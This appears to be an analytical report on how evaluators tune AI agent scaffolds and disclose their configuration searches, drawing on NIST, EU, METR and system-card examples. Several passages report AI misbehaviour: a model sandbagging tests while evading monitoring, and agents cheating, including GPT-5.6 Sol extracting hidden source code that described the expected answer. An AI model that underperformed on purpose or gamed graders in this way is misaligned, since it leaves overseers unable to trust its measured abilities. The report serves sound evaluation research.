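The most detailed rules about search histories come from the Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It wrote them for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Evaluators should divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks is for manual experiments and a first look at how the model behaves.
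- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the tasks, is for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
- An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20 to 30%, is for the reported score alone, after tuning has ended.

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. If a benchmark has no predefined split between tuning and evaluation tasks, they should make one and document how they allocated the tasks. The Network calls tuning on tasks whose results are reported "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

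A laboratory with 50 tasks could use 3 for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for the final test. With so few test tasks, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points at a success rate of 40%. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. A laboratory with 5,000 tasks would not need 3,500 for tuning, and one with only 50 has good reason to tune on fewer than 35 if it mainly wants an accurate score.

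The Network also recommends using the exploratory tasks to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores, because a model sometimes performs worse through one provider than another, for instance when the provider has compressed it to save memory. But five tasks could reveal only a severe problem, since a model that solves half of all such tasks will solve at most one of five about 19% of the time.

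For every iteration, evaluators should document what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and the reason for the final choice. The laboratory's log might begin like this:

| Configuration | Change | Reason | Tuning tasks solved, of 35 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short prompt and command line | Baseline | 11 | Yes |
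| 2 | Instruction to test all work before submitting | Unchecked answers on tuning tasks 4, 9, 17 and 22 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | Web browser | Agent guessed at software commands on tasks 6 and 30 | 13 | No |
| 4 | Deletion of old tool output | Agent lost track of its goal on tasks 12, 13 and 28 | 15 | Yes |

The column of reasons addresses a difficulty that Gelman and Loken raised, because it shows which results led to each change even when the evaluator never compared alternatives. The column of results also exposes weak decisions. The laboratory discarded the browser over a one-task difference, which could easily have been luck, so a later team might want to test the browser again.

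The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs and to label each run with its purpose, such as debugging, development or the final test. They should record the model version, provider, code version and all relevant settings. If the labels are honest, anyone with the logs can count how often a laboratory ran the final test. But evaluators apply the labels themselves, so a laboratory that didn't like its first test score could relabel the run as debugging and start again, unless its software attached the label and the time before the run began.

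In the glossary, the Network calls preregistration best practice. Its version includes reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before preparing the model for testing. For an agent, a preregistered plan could set the division of tasks, the number of configurations to try and the rule for choosing among them, but not the wording of the prompts.

### Agents are formally out of scope

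The Network lists agentic evaluations among the subjects it doesn't cover, but says its practices "apply to many agentic evaluations as well". It says agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the isolated environments they run in, and refers evaluators to four other documents on these. They include the draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an example protocol METR published in 2024, and the benchmark checklist from Zhu and colleagues.

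An evaluator who took the exclusion literally would ignore the rules about separate task sets and discarded settings, and would not find them in the checklist, which has no item on how evaluators tune their agents. Yet the rules don't depend on whether a model gives a single answer or carries out a long task. If anything, they matter more for agents, because a scaffold has more parts to adjust than a prompt and agent benchmarks usually have fewer tasks. Following them also costs more for agents, because each task that an evaluator sets aside was expensive to build.

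NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guidance covers both language models and agent systems, and has sections on setting objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST asked the public which of its practices were already established and which were still emerging. The draft uses the term "performance optimisation" for what others call elicitation. The Network, which was still citing the January draft in July, refers readers to the draft for more detail on how to adjust prompts and settings.

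The agreement between the two documents is not independent support for their recommendations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the international network's members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. According to NIST (2026), the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft.

### Who gets to see the record

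A laboratory can keep thorough records of the variants it tried without disclosing them. The Network says that tuning records allow "others" to assess whether the final test was fair, but it doesn't say who they are or when they should receive the records.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also show compliance by other means, and that the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to a model.

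Developers who sign the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report details how the developer identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) notes that Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the additional documentation the Act requires for these models.

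Appendix 3 of that chapter sets standards for evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises its elicitation requirements: developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, and must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include adapting scaffolds, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the amount of computation. The chapter's opening principles allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). Signatories may therefore have good reasons to try three configurations for one model and 200 for another.

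The elicitation standard concerns how well developers search, and a developer could meet it without counting the configurations she tried. Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network mentions in a footnote. Reproducibility adds little reason to disclose the search, because another team can reproduce a score from the final configuration alone. External validity adds more, because it requires results to hold outside the test, and a score inflated by 15 points through selection will not. Whether the AI Office receives search histories may therefore depend on how strictly it applies the external validity requirement and on what it asks developers to send.

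METR's (2025) example safety framework, which is based on the Code, has separate headings for record keeping and public documentation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. Its minimum includes the evaluation's purpose and methods, the model's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It does not list the number of configurations or the choice of tuning tasks, although an evaluator could reasonably include them under methods.

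Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expects evaluators to use report templates more and mentions one from CAISI, but warns that templates have to stay flexible. A template would be a convenient place for a few lines on how an agent was tuned.

| Guidance | What evaluators record or report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Causes of failed test runs, warning signs, attestation | No particular audience for the report; a third party may review the test transcripts |
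| AI Security Institute | Techniques that worked and techniques that failed | Colleagues |
| The Network | Every iteration, discarded settings, labelled logs | Unspecified "others" |
| EU Code | Model Report on systemic risks, with further documentation under Measure 10.1 | The AI Office receives the Model Report |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | The public, with more detail for trusted bodies and developers |

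### May evaluators repair the agent during the test?

Suppose the laboratory has frozen its agent and run it on the 12 test tasks. In three of the transcripts, the agent stops halfway and waits for someone to approve its plan. METR would regard this as a spurious failure and let the laboratory add a line to the prompt and rerun those tasks. Under the Network's rules, evaluators must develop prompt changes on data other than the test tasks, so the three failures would stand.

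The two organisations disagree mainly about faults in how the agent behaves, and less about faults in the test itself. The Network expects evaluators to keep finding bugs during an evaluation. It advises them to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, document each problem, and decide whether to rerun the affected part. Both organisations would therefore let the laboratory fix code that cut off the task instructions.

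METR's position is strongest when the score will inform a decision about safety. An attacker whose agent stops to ask for approval will add the missing line within minutes, so a score that includes those three failures underestimates what the agent could do for an attacker. If the agent would solve 40% of tasks without stopping but loses three of 12 to this fault, its expected score is 30%, because it can succeed only on the other nine. With so few tuning tasks, some faults will first appear in the test, however careful the laboratory has been, and it has no more tasks for a new test set.

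The case for the stricter rule is that the laboratory decides which failures are spurious after it has seen them. Suppose that the agent has a 40% chance of solving any task on any attempt, and that it stopped for approval because it was stuck, so the new line in the prompt has no effect. Rerunning three failed tasks would still add 1.2 solved tasks on average, or 10 points. Counting the three runs as successes instead would add 25 points. The gain from reruns would be smaller in practice because the tasks that an agent fails tend to be harder than average, but reruns could still only raise the score, because nobody reruns lucky successes.

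With these numbers, refusing a justified repair lowers the score by 10 points, and allowing a useless one raises it by 10. An outsider can't tell from the final score which of these happened, and the laboratory may not be sure either. METR's definitions help somewhat because they exclude any fix that suits only one task, but they still depend on an evaluator's judgement about failures whose outcome she knows.

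The laboratory could remove much of the problem by repeating every run that the fault could have affected, whether or not the agent passed. If its code cut off long instructions, the laboratory should rerun every test task with long instructions, including any that the agent solved. A change to the prompt affects all 12 tasks, so it should rerun all 12. A useless change would then leave the expected score at 40%, provided the laboratory doesn't keep making changes until it likes the result. The Network allows evaluators to rerun "affected portions" of an evaluation, and this rule would be a sensible way to define them.

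The laboratory can also publish both scores. The score from the frozen run better estimates the share of such tasks that this agent solves. The repaired score is more useful for judging what the model could do for someone willing to fix small faults. METR already lets evaluators decide during tuning which kinds of failure they will patch on the test set. If the laboratory listed those kinds of failure before the test and published the list, readers would know which repairs it had planned and which it thought of only after seeing the results.

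### A model disclosure

The laboratory could publish the following statement with its score, send the full log of 20 configurations to a regulator, and keep the transcripts in case a reviewer asks for them. If some prompts would help an attacker, it could leave them out of the public version without changing the numbers.

> Before running any agent, we randomly divided 50 command-line tasks into three sets: 3 for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for the final test. A colleague who wrote no prompts kept the test tasks until we had frozen the agent. We compared 20 configurations on the tuning tasks, with one complete run each, and stopped four other runs early because of faults in our code. The first configuration solved 11 tasks and the best, which we chose, solved 19 (54%). All our changes came from reading transcripts of exploratory and tuning tasks, and our log gives each change, the reason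 for it and its effect. We started from an open-source scaffold whose prompt contains two worked examples. Our colleague compared these with all 50 tasks and found no overlap, but we do not know which tasks the scaffold's developers used to develop it. We froze the agent on 3 June and ran it once on the test tasks, where it solved 5 of 12 (42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 68%). As planned, we also ran the first configuration once on the same tasks, and it solved 4. We later discovered that our code had cut off all instructions longer than 4,000 characters. This affected four test tasks, one of which the agent had solved, and no other tasks. We fixed the code, changed nothing else and reran all four. The agent solved two, raising its score to 6 of 12 (50%). We did not try fine-tuning the model or running several copies of it together. We know of no other easy change that would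 improve the result dramatically.

The agent's score fell by 12 points between the tuning tasks and the frozen test. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 equally good, independent configurations would produce a fall of about 15 points by chance. The chosen configuration solved only one more test task than the first one tried. The tuning may therefore have achieved very little, although 12 tasks are too few to be sure. A reader worried about misuse would look instead at the repaired score and the two techniques the laboratory never tried.

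## What developers' system cards say about tuning

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, risks and safety tests. Google calls its version a model card. A card's writers can ask the team that tuned the agent what it tried, so a card would be a convenient place to publish a search history. In the summaries, corrections and test descriptions of recent cards, developers disclose more about final configurations than about how they arrived at them. One partial exception is a correction in which Anthropic mentions in passing that it had scored more than one configuration.

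### Labels on the final configuration

The trade magazine R&D World (2026) collected scores from Anthropic's cards and OpenAI's launch materials. In BrowseComp, an agent searches the web for hard-to-find facts. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, single agent | 88.0% | 84.3% | 84.4% (no label) |
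| BrowseComp, multi-agent | 93.3% | 88.5% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 59.0% | 49.8% | 41.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.5% | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 82.7% | 83.4% (with Codex CLI) |

The labels matter for comparisons. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are practically tied on BrowseComp when both run as single agents, but Opus 4.8 leads by four points with its multi-agent score. That score is also slightly higher than the single-agent score of Mythos 5, a stronger model. On the exam, tools add between 5.5 points for Mythos 5 and 10.8 for GPT-5.5.

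On Terminal-Bench, the label identifies GPT-5.5's scaffold as Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI's customers also use Codex CLI, so OpenAI presumably didn't build it for this benchmark. But someone could still have chosen its settings by comparing results on the test tasks, and the label wouldn't show that. A modest amount of such tuning could account for GPT-5.5's 0.7-point lead over Opus 4.8.

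The model version is sometimes the most important part of the configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test in which an agent plans and runs a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that refuses such a task scores low however capable it is, so using this variant is a form of elicitation. The summary discloses which variant was used, but a reader would also need to know how much work went into the scaffold for each of the three models.

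### A correction to Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores

After publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's multi-agent BrowseComp score from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved checking program had flagged 11 cases in which the agent reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic extended the scaffold's blacklist to remove the leaked material and reran those 11 questions. The agent still solved eight of them.

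Readers can check much of this. Losing three questions lowered the score by 0.24 points, so the test had roughly 1,250 questions. If the agent had failed all 11 reruns, its score would still have been about 85.9%. Rerunning only suspicious successes can lower a score but never raise it. The opposite is true of rerunning failures, which METR allows when they are spurious. Anthropic changed the blacklist after the first run, so its scaffold wasn't strictly frozen, but the change removed an unfair advantage and Anthropic reported its effect in the correction.

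The same list of corrections includes the sentence "Only the best-scoring single-agent config was re-verified." Anthropic must therefore have scored at least two single-agent configurations, apparently on the BrowseComp questions themselves. The sentence doesn't specify how many there were or how they differed. If they differed only in token budget, the largest budget probably won for a predictable reason rather than by luck, but if they were ten prompts of similar quality, most of the winner's lead would be luck.

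Either way, picking the configuration that happened to score best can't have added much by luck alone. With 1,250 questions and a success rate near 85%, the standard error is about one percentage point. By the formula used earlier for the invented laboratory, the best of four equally good, independent configurations would score about one point too high, and the best of 20 about two points too high. The laboratory's figure was 13 points. But this calculation leaves out any gain from fitting the search tool to the questions, which could be larger.

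### A thinner correction

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a change log. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations." HealthBench tests answers to medical questions and isn't an agent benchmark, but a developer could log a correction to an agent's results in the same way.

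According to this entry, OpenAI ran the first evaluation with a wrong setting and later noticed. The entry doesn't identify the setting or give the old values, so only a reader who saved the earlier version of the card can tell whether the error raised or lowered the score. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI looked equally hard for faults in the results of the older models it compared with Astra. If developers investigate only scores that look too low, their corrections will tend to raise the new model's results. The entry gives no sign that this happened, but readers could have checked if it had included the few kinds of details that Anthropic gave in its BrowseComp correction.

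In the same log, OpenAI clarified on 9 September which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. It also explains in the card that half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. Developers could describe tuning for agent tests just as briefly, for example by stating that nobody had used any of the test tasks to develop the scaffold.

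### Five attempts or five configurations

Cards often report several attempts per task, which readers can easily mistake for several configurations. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 50 tasks on every attempt, independently of what happened before. Four developers could then all mention the number five and publish quite different scores:

| What the developer does | Expected score |
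|---|---|
| Runs one configuration five times and reports the average | 40% |
| Runs one configuration five times and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds | 92% |
| Runs five equally good configurations once each and reports the best score | 48% |
| Runs five equally good configurations five times each and reports the best average | 44% |

In the first row, the extra attempts cut the score's standard error from about 7 points to about 3. The second row measures a different quantity, often written "pass@5", which is useful if an attacker can try five times and recognise a success. Only the last two rows show selection bias, and repeating each configuration cuts it by more than half.

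These differences depend on how much the agent's results vary from run to run. If the agent always solves the same 20 tasks and never the other 30, all four developers will report 40%. Real agents' results vary to some degree, and a reader needs the results of each attempt on each task to see how much.

A scaffold that runs five copies of a model to share the work is still one configuration. On BrowseComp, Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher with a multi-agent scaffold than with a single agent. That gain comes from a more elaborate agent, and probably also from more computation. It is not selection bias, although either score could also contain some.

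Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses "configuration" in yet another sense. It describes them as "two configurations" of one model, which differ in their safeguards. Fable blocks more requests about biology and computer security. The phrase doesn't imply that Anthropic tried two scaffolds and kept the better one. Different safeguards can still affect test scores. The models' predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 84.3% and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, according to R&D World. The safeguards may have interfered with some tasks, or the gap may be due to chance.

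For some claims, the number of attempts matters more than the number of configurations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These successes show that such results are possible, but a reader would need to know how many problems the testers tried, and how much they helped the models, to estimate the chance that the models will solve a customer's next open problem.

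### Held-out data in tests of AI research

The term "held-out" poses a similar difficulty in OpenAI's newest card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's descriptions of five tests that OpenAI used to judge whether its models could speed up AI research. In one, MLE-Bench Revised, an agent trains and refines a machine-learning model on data from a competition, and OpenAI scores the model's predictions on held-out examples.

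Two searches can take place in such a test. The agent searches for a good machine-learning model and may try dozens before submitting one. The held-out examples prevent this search from inflating its score, because the agent can't use them to choose a model. The evaluator may also be searching for a good scaffold. If she tries ten prompts on the same competitions and keeps the one with the highest average score, she is selecting for luck and for fit to those particular competitions. The held-out examples don't prevent this, so she would need separate competitions that played no part in her choice of prompt.

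In another of the tests, PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has to improve a trained language model with further training "within a fixed budget of time and compute". This limit makes runs comparable, but it doesn't restrict how much time and computing power the evaluator could use on the scaffold beforehand.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the tests used to assess whether a model meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results mattered for the decision. It would also guard against selective use of the results if OpenAI had divided the tests before seeing any scores, since a developer that divides them afterwards could move a test with an inconvenient result into the second group.

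Changes to the tests make it harder to follow a developer's tuning over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card of December 2025 listed four tests of AI research ability: OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Only MLE-Bench reappears among the five tests for GPT-6.2, in a revised form. Even if OpenAI had published how many scaffolds it tried for each model, readers could compare its efforts on one test at most.

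Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about four pages on decontamination, which means keeping benchmark questions and answers out of a model's training data. Decontamination prevents the model from memorising the test, but developers can still tune the scaffold on the test tasks after training. The card also has a section on reproducing its results on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, but instructions for reproducing a score needn't mention the configurations that developers tried and discarded.

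### What these passages disclose

The table compares the passages discussed above with the three proposed disclosures and adds a column for the final configuration. A dash means the passage itself does not contain the information.

| Passage | Configurations tried | Tasks that guided the choice | Freezing | Scaffold, attempts or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp corrections | Partly: at least two single-agent configurations | Partly: apparently the test questions | Partly: a later change to the blacklist | Partly: single-agent or multi-agent |
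| Claude Opus 5.5, summary of the influence test | – | – | – | Partly: model variant |
| GPT-5.5, label on the Terminal-Bench score | – | – | – | Partly: name of the scaffold |
| GPT-6 Astra, HealthBench correction | – | – | Partly: a later change to the settings | – |
| GPT-6.2, description of MLE-Bench Revised | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2, description of PostTrainBench Lite | – | – | – | Partly: existence of a fixed budget |

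None of the passages fully states any of the three disclosures. But they are short extracts from long documents, so information marked with a dash may appear elsewhere in the card. Even if a card never mentioned tuning, the developer might still have had held-out tasks and kept a log of every run. Its engineers may not have thought to summarize the log, or the company may have preferred to keep it private. A reader can conclude only that she can't use the search history to interpret the score.

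### Reasons developers give for their choices

Developers explain some of their testing choices, and several of these explanations help readers judge whether a score is too low. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it did not rerun its safety evaluations for the "pro" version, which uses the same model with more computation in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies". That assumption is plausible for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but less safe for difficult agent tasks, where extra computation may let the system succeed more often. The BrowseComp results suggest that it does, though they come from a multi-agent scaffold, which isn't the same as GPT-5's parallel setting.

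Anthropic came close to calling one result in its Mythos 5.2 system card a lower bound. Teams had used the model on difficult biology tasks, and thezvi quotes part of the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed at least partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. A better scaffold might therefore have produced better results. This matters because Anthropic decided the model remained below its second threshold for biological risk, and no team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

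The quoted findings don't show how much the faulty tools lowered those scores. They also describe weaknesses that better tools probably wouldn't fix, such as citing research only shallowly connected to the problem and overestimating the novelty of a minor variation. Anthropic could settle part of the question by repairing the tools and repeating the exercise with new teams, but that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to list the operational problems and mark which reports they affected.

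A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which no work on the scaffold would reveal. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could do this in tests without being detected. Thezvi suspects that something similar, conscious or not, explains why GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests. Evaluators may instead have put less work into configuring the newer model, or reused a configuration that suited the older one. A record of the configurations tried for both models would help readers judge that explanation, but it couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

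Anthropic based its conclusion about AI research partly on evidence other than benchmarks. It judged Opus 5.5 to be "far from substituting" for its research staff, and its internal measures didn't show that AI had produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development. A company measuring its own rate of progress has no test set to hold back, so readers would instead want to know whether Anthropic chose its measures and the twofold threshold before it looked at the data.

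OpenAI warns that the safety scores in its Astra card are generally not comparable with those in previous cards, because graders, datasets and other details of the evaluations change over time. The card's scores for an older model may also come from a later version of that model than the one OpenAI originally tested. Retesting old models under current conditions is better than copying their original scores, but the comparison is fair only if the older model also gets a configuration that suits it.

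### Google's cards since 2025

Google publishes much more than it did in early 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. A card followed within weeks. In the 9 May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

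By November 2025, Google DeepMind was publishing safety reports separately from its model cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks in four areas, including machine-learning research. Google DeepMind explains on its frontier safety page that these reports contain the full evaluation results and that the model cards summarize them. Anyone auditing Google's disclosures therefore has to read both, because reading only the cards would probably miss some of what Google disclosed.

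The Gemini section of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards that Google published or updated in 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October. Each card has only one date. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, so readers can't tell from the list that a card existed in May or that the model launched without one. OpenAI's dated change log is more useful for tracing this history.

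The increase in documents is progress, but it isn't evidence that Google now discloses more about tuning. Some cards also depend on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its approach to evaluating content safety. This is sensible when the procedure hasn't changed, but for an agent test, readers would also need to know whether anyone had retuned the scaffold for the new model. The cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated about three weeks apart. With so little time between models, evaluators might reuse a scaffold tuned for the previous model and underestimate the new one.

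## What reports by METR and the safety institutes say about tuning

Independent evaluators also tune agents, though they have less reason than developers to want a high score. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in the United States have all published results for agents whose scaffolds they wrote, chose or adjusted. METR has also studied the effect of its own scaffolds several times since 2024.

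### New tasks for old scaffolds

METR (2024) compared four scaffolds to learn how large a safety margin evaluators should add for improvements that a developer, or someone who stole the model, might make after the test. The scaffolds roughly followed a year of METR's own development work. The simplest had a short prompt and could run Bash commands and Python code. The most elaborate also had tools for editing files, browsing and vision. At every step it generated eight possible actions and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, rated highest.

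METR's main task suite had informed its work on the scaffolds it was testing, so METR used new tasks to avoid overfitting. It collected 195 new tasks and excluded some candidates because they had not been held out. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the success rate rose from 30% with the simplest scaffold to 38% with the most elaborate, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-4 had made a much larger difference, raising a simple agent's success rate from 5% to 30%.

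For some groups of new tasks, METR first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the group only if the agent succeeded at least once. METR warns that this may exaggerate the differences between agents near that level of ability. It also spent most of its tuning effort on the GPT-4 agents and then applied the same techniques to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the measured gap between the two models may come from unequal tuning.

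In September 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Neither model outperformed the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A year of scaffold work had raised GPT-4's score by at most eight points, so the value of tuning evidently depends on how well the existing scaffold suits the model. METR still uses Triframe, a scaffold it first developed for o1-preview.

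### Development tasks, and a test without any

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a development suite for improving the scaffold and a held-out test suite of 83 tasks. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly in METR's basic scaffold and significantly better in Triframe. In that version of Triframe, the model writes a plan, proposes six commands and rates each twice, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average rating. The report identifies which tasks guided the tuning and shows that METR used at least two scaffolds. METR probably tried more configurations, because improving a scaffold usually takes many small changes.

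METR had no development suite specific to its test of AI research ability. The test used six tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that human experts worked on for eight hours each. Improvements made on METR's general development suite had not carried over well to this kind of work. METR chose a scaffold called AIDE, which had beaten Triframe in "initial runs", and set the length of each attempt partly through a small experiment. It presumably made these comparisons on RE-Bench itself, since it had no separate tasks. It therefore tuned less, which limited the selection bias but left more of the model's ability undiscovered. It could have tuned on five tasks and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each task, but that would have required six separate searches.

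*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current evaluation routine. Staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold and adjust it to remove spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. The routine is consistent with METR's 2024 guidelines, and the description identifies the tuning data for every model evaluated this way. METR doesn't say there how many adjustments staff made, which can differ from model to model.

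Reusing test tasks across models can also weaken a held-out test set. Of the 83 test tasks for DeepSeek-V3, 76 came from the o1-preview evaluation. METR staff read transcripts of failed test runs, so they may remember those failures when they adjust a scaffold for the next model, even if they tune only on development tasks. The effect is probably small with general scaffolds and this many tasks. But "held-out" here means only that nobody tuned on the test tasks for the current model; the evaluators may already have seen other agents attempt them.

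### Four scaffolds for two models

METR summarises an agent's results as a time horizon, the length of task on which the agent should succeed half the time. To find it, METR measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Small changes in the success rate can change the time horizon a lot. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR marked 14 of 385 runs (about 4%) as failures because the agent had cheated, which lowered the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A prompt that turned a similar share of runs from failures into successes could raise the estimate just as much.

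METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference in performance between its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and the developers' coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR mostly uses its own scaffolds, and some readers doubted its results because the developers have put far more work into their agents and optimised them for their own models. ReAct just takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. It then redrew its data at random many times (bootstrapping) to see how easily chance could reverse each result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

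METR looked for technical faults in the tasks where Claude Code and Codex had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and it re-scored some correct answers that the grader had rejected. These checks could only help Claude Code and Codex, which makes it more convincing that neither outperformed METR's scaffolds. However, unequal tuning may have hurt them. METR calls its versions of the two scaffolds rough and thinks that a prompt against giving up early might help moderately. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, which resembles the failures that METR tells evaluators in its guidelines to fix before a test.

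METR also discloses in its footnotes that three earlier experiments with Claude Code or Codex produced no major improvement over its own scaffolds. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, and METR used those scaffolds for the two models' main results. If METR followed its usual procedure and chose them on its development set, the choice added no selection bias. If it chose them from the preliminary measurements, each score is biased upward because METR picked the better of two scaffolds. By the earlier formula, that bias is about half of the standard error specific to each scaffold.

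METR tried three scaffolds with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was less than an hour with the Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's main scaffold. The model also seemed to do worse with a simple scaffold that condenses long conversations than with the main one. METR could not run all three on the same tasks, and it acknowledges that the simple scaffold had received much less work. A count of the versions tried for each scaffold would help readers judge how much this difference in work affected the results.

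As an extreme case of selection, METR calculated in the same report the horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent that does as well on each task as the best of all the agents it had tested on that task. This horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to show that its tasks could still measure longer horizons, and it warned that this method picks whichever agent was "luckiest" on each task.

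### Re-running the older models

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which UK AISI develops. It re-ran 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, needed major changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to check whether the change of software mattered. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The difference nearly disappeared on the new tasks, where o3's time horizon, for example, was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

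These checks matter because METR uses the results to estimate how fast AI agents are improving. Its estimate of the time in which horizons double, using models since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. If the new scaffolds had suited recent models better than old ones, some of that acceleration would have come from METR's own software. The comparison on the new tasks suggests that little of it did. GPT-5 is less certain. Its estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, but it was not among the models that METR ran in both systems. METR attributes changes of this kind mainly to the new tasks and to noise. (In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.)

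### GPT-5.6 Sol and the wording of prompts

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

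METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The record of which prompts were tried therefore matters even if none of them makes the agent more capable. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt may favour one that encourages cheating if the grader misses some of it, or one that discourages cheating if the grader counts it all as failure. In its Sol report, METR names the scaffold and says that OpenAI supplied a setup guide for Codex, but it doesn't mention a development set, how many prompts were tried or whether the scaffold was frozen. METR's usual routine may have covered the development set and the order of the tests, but readers have to assume this.

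### One scaffold for every model

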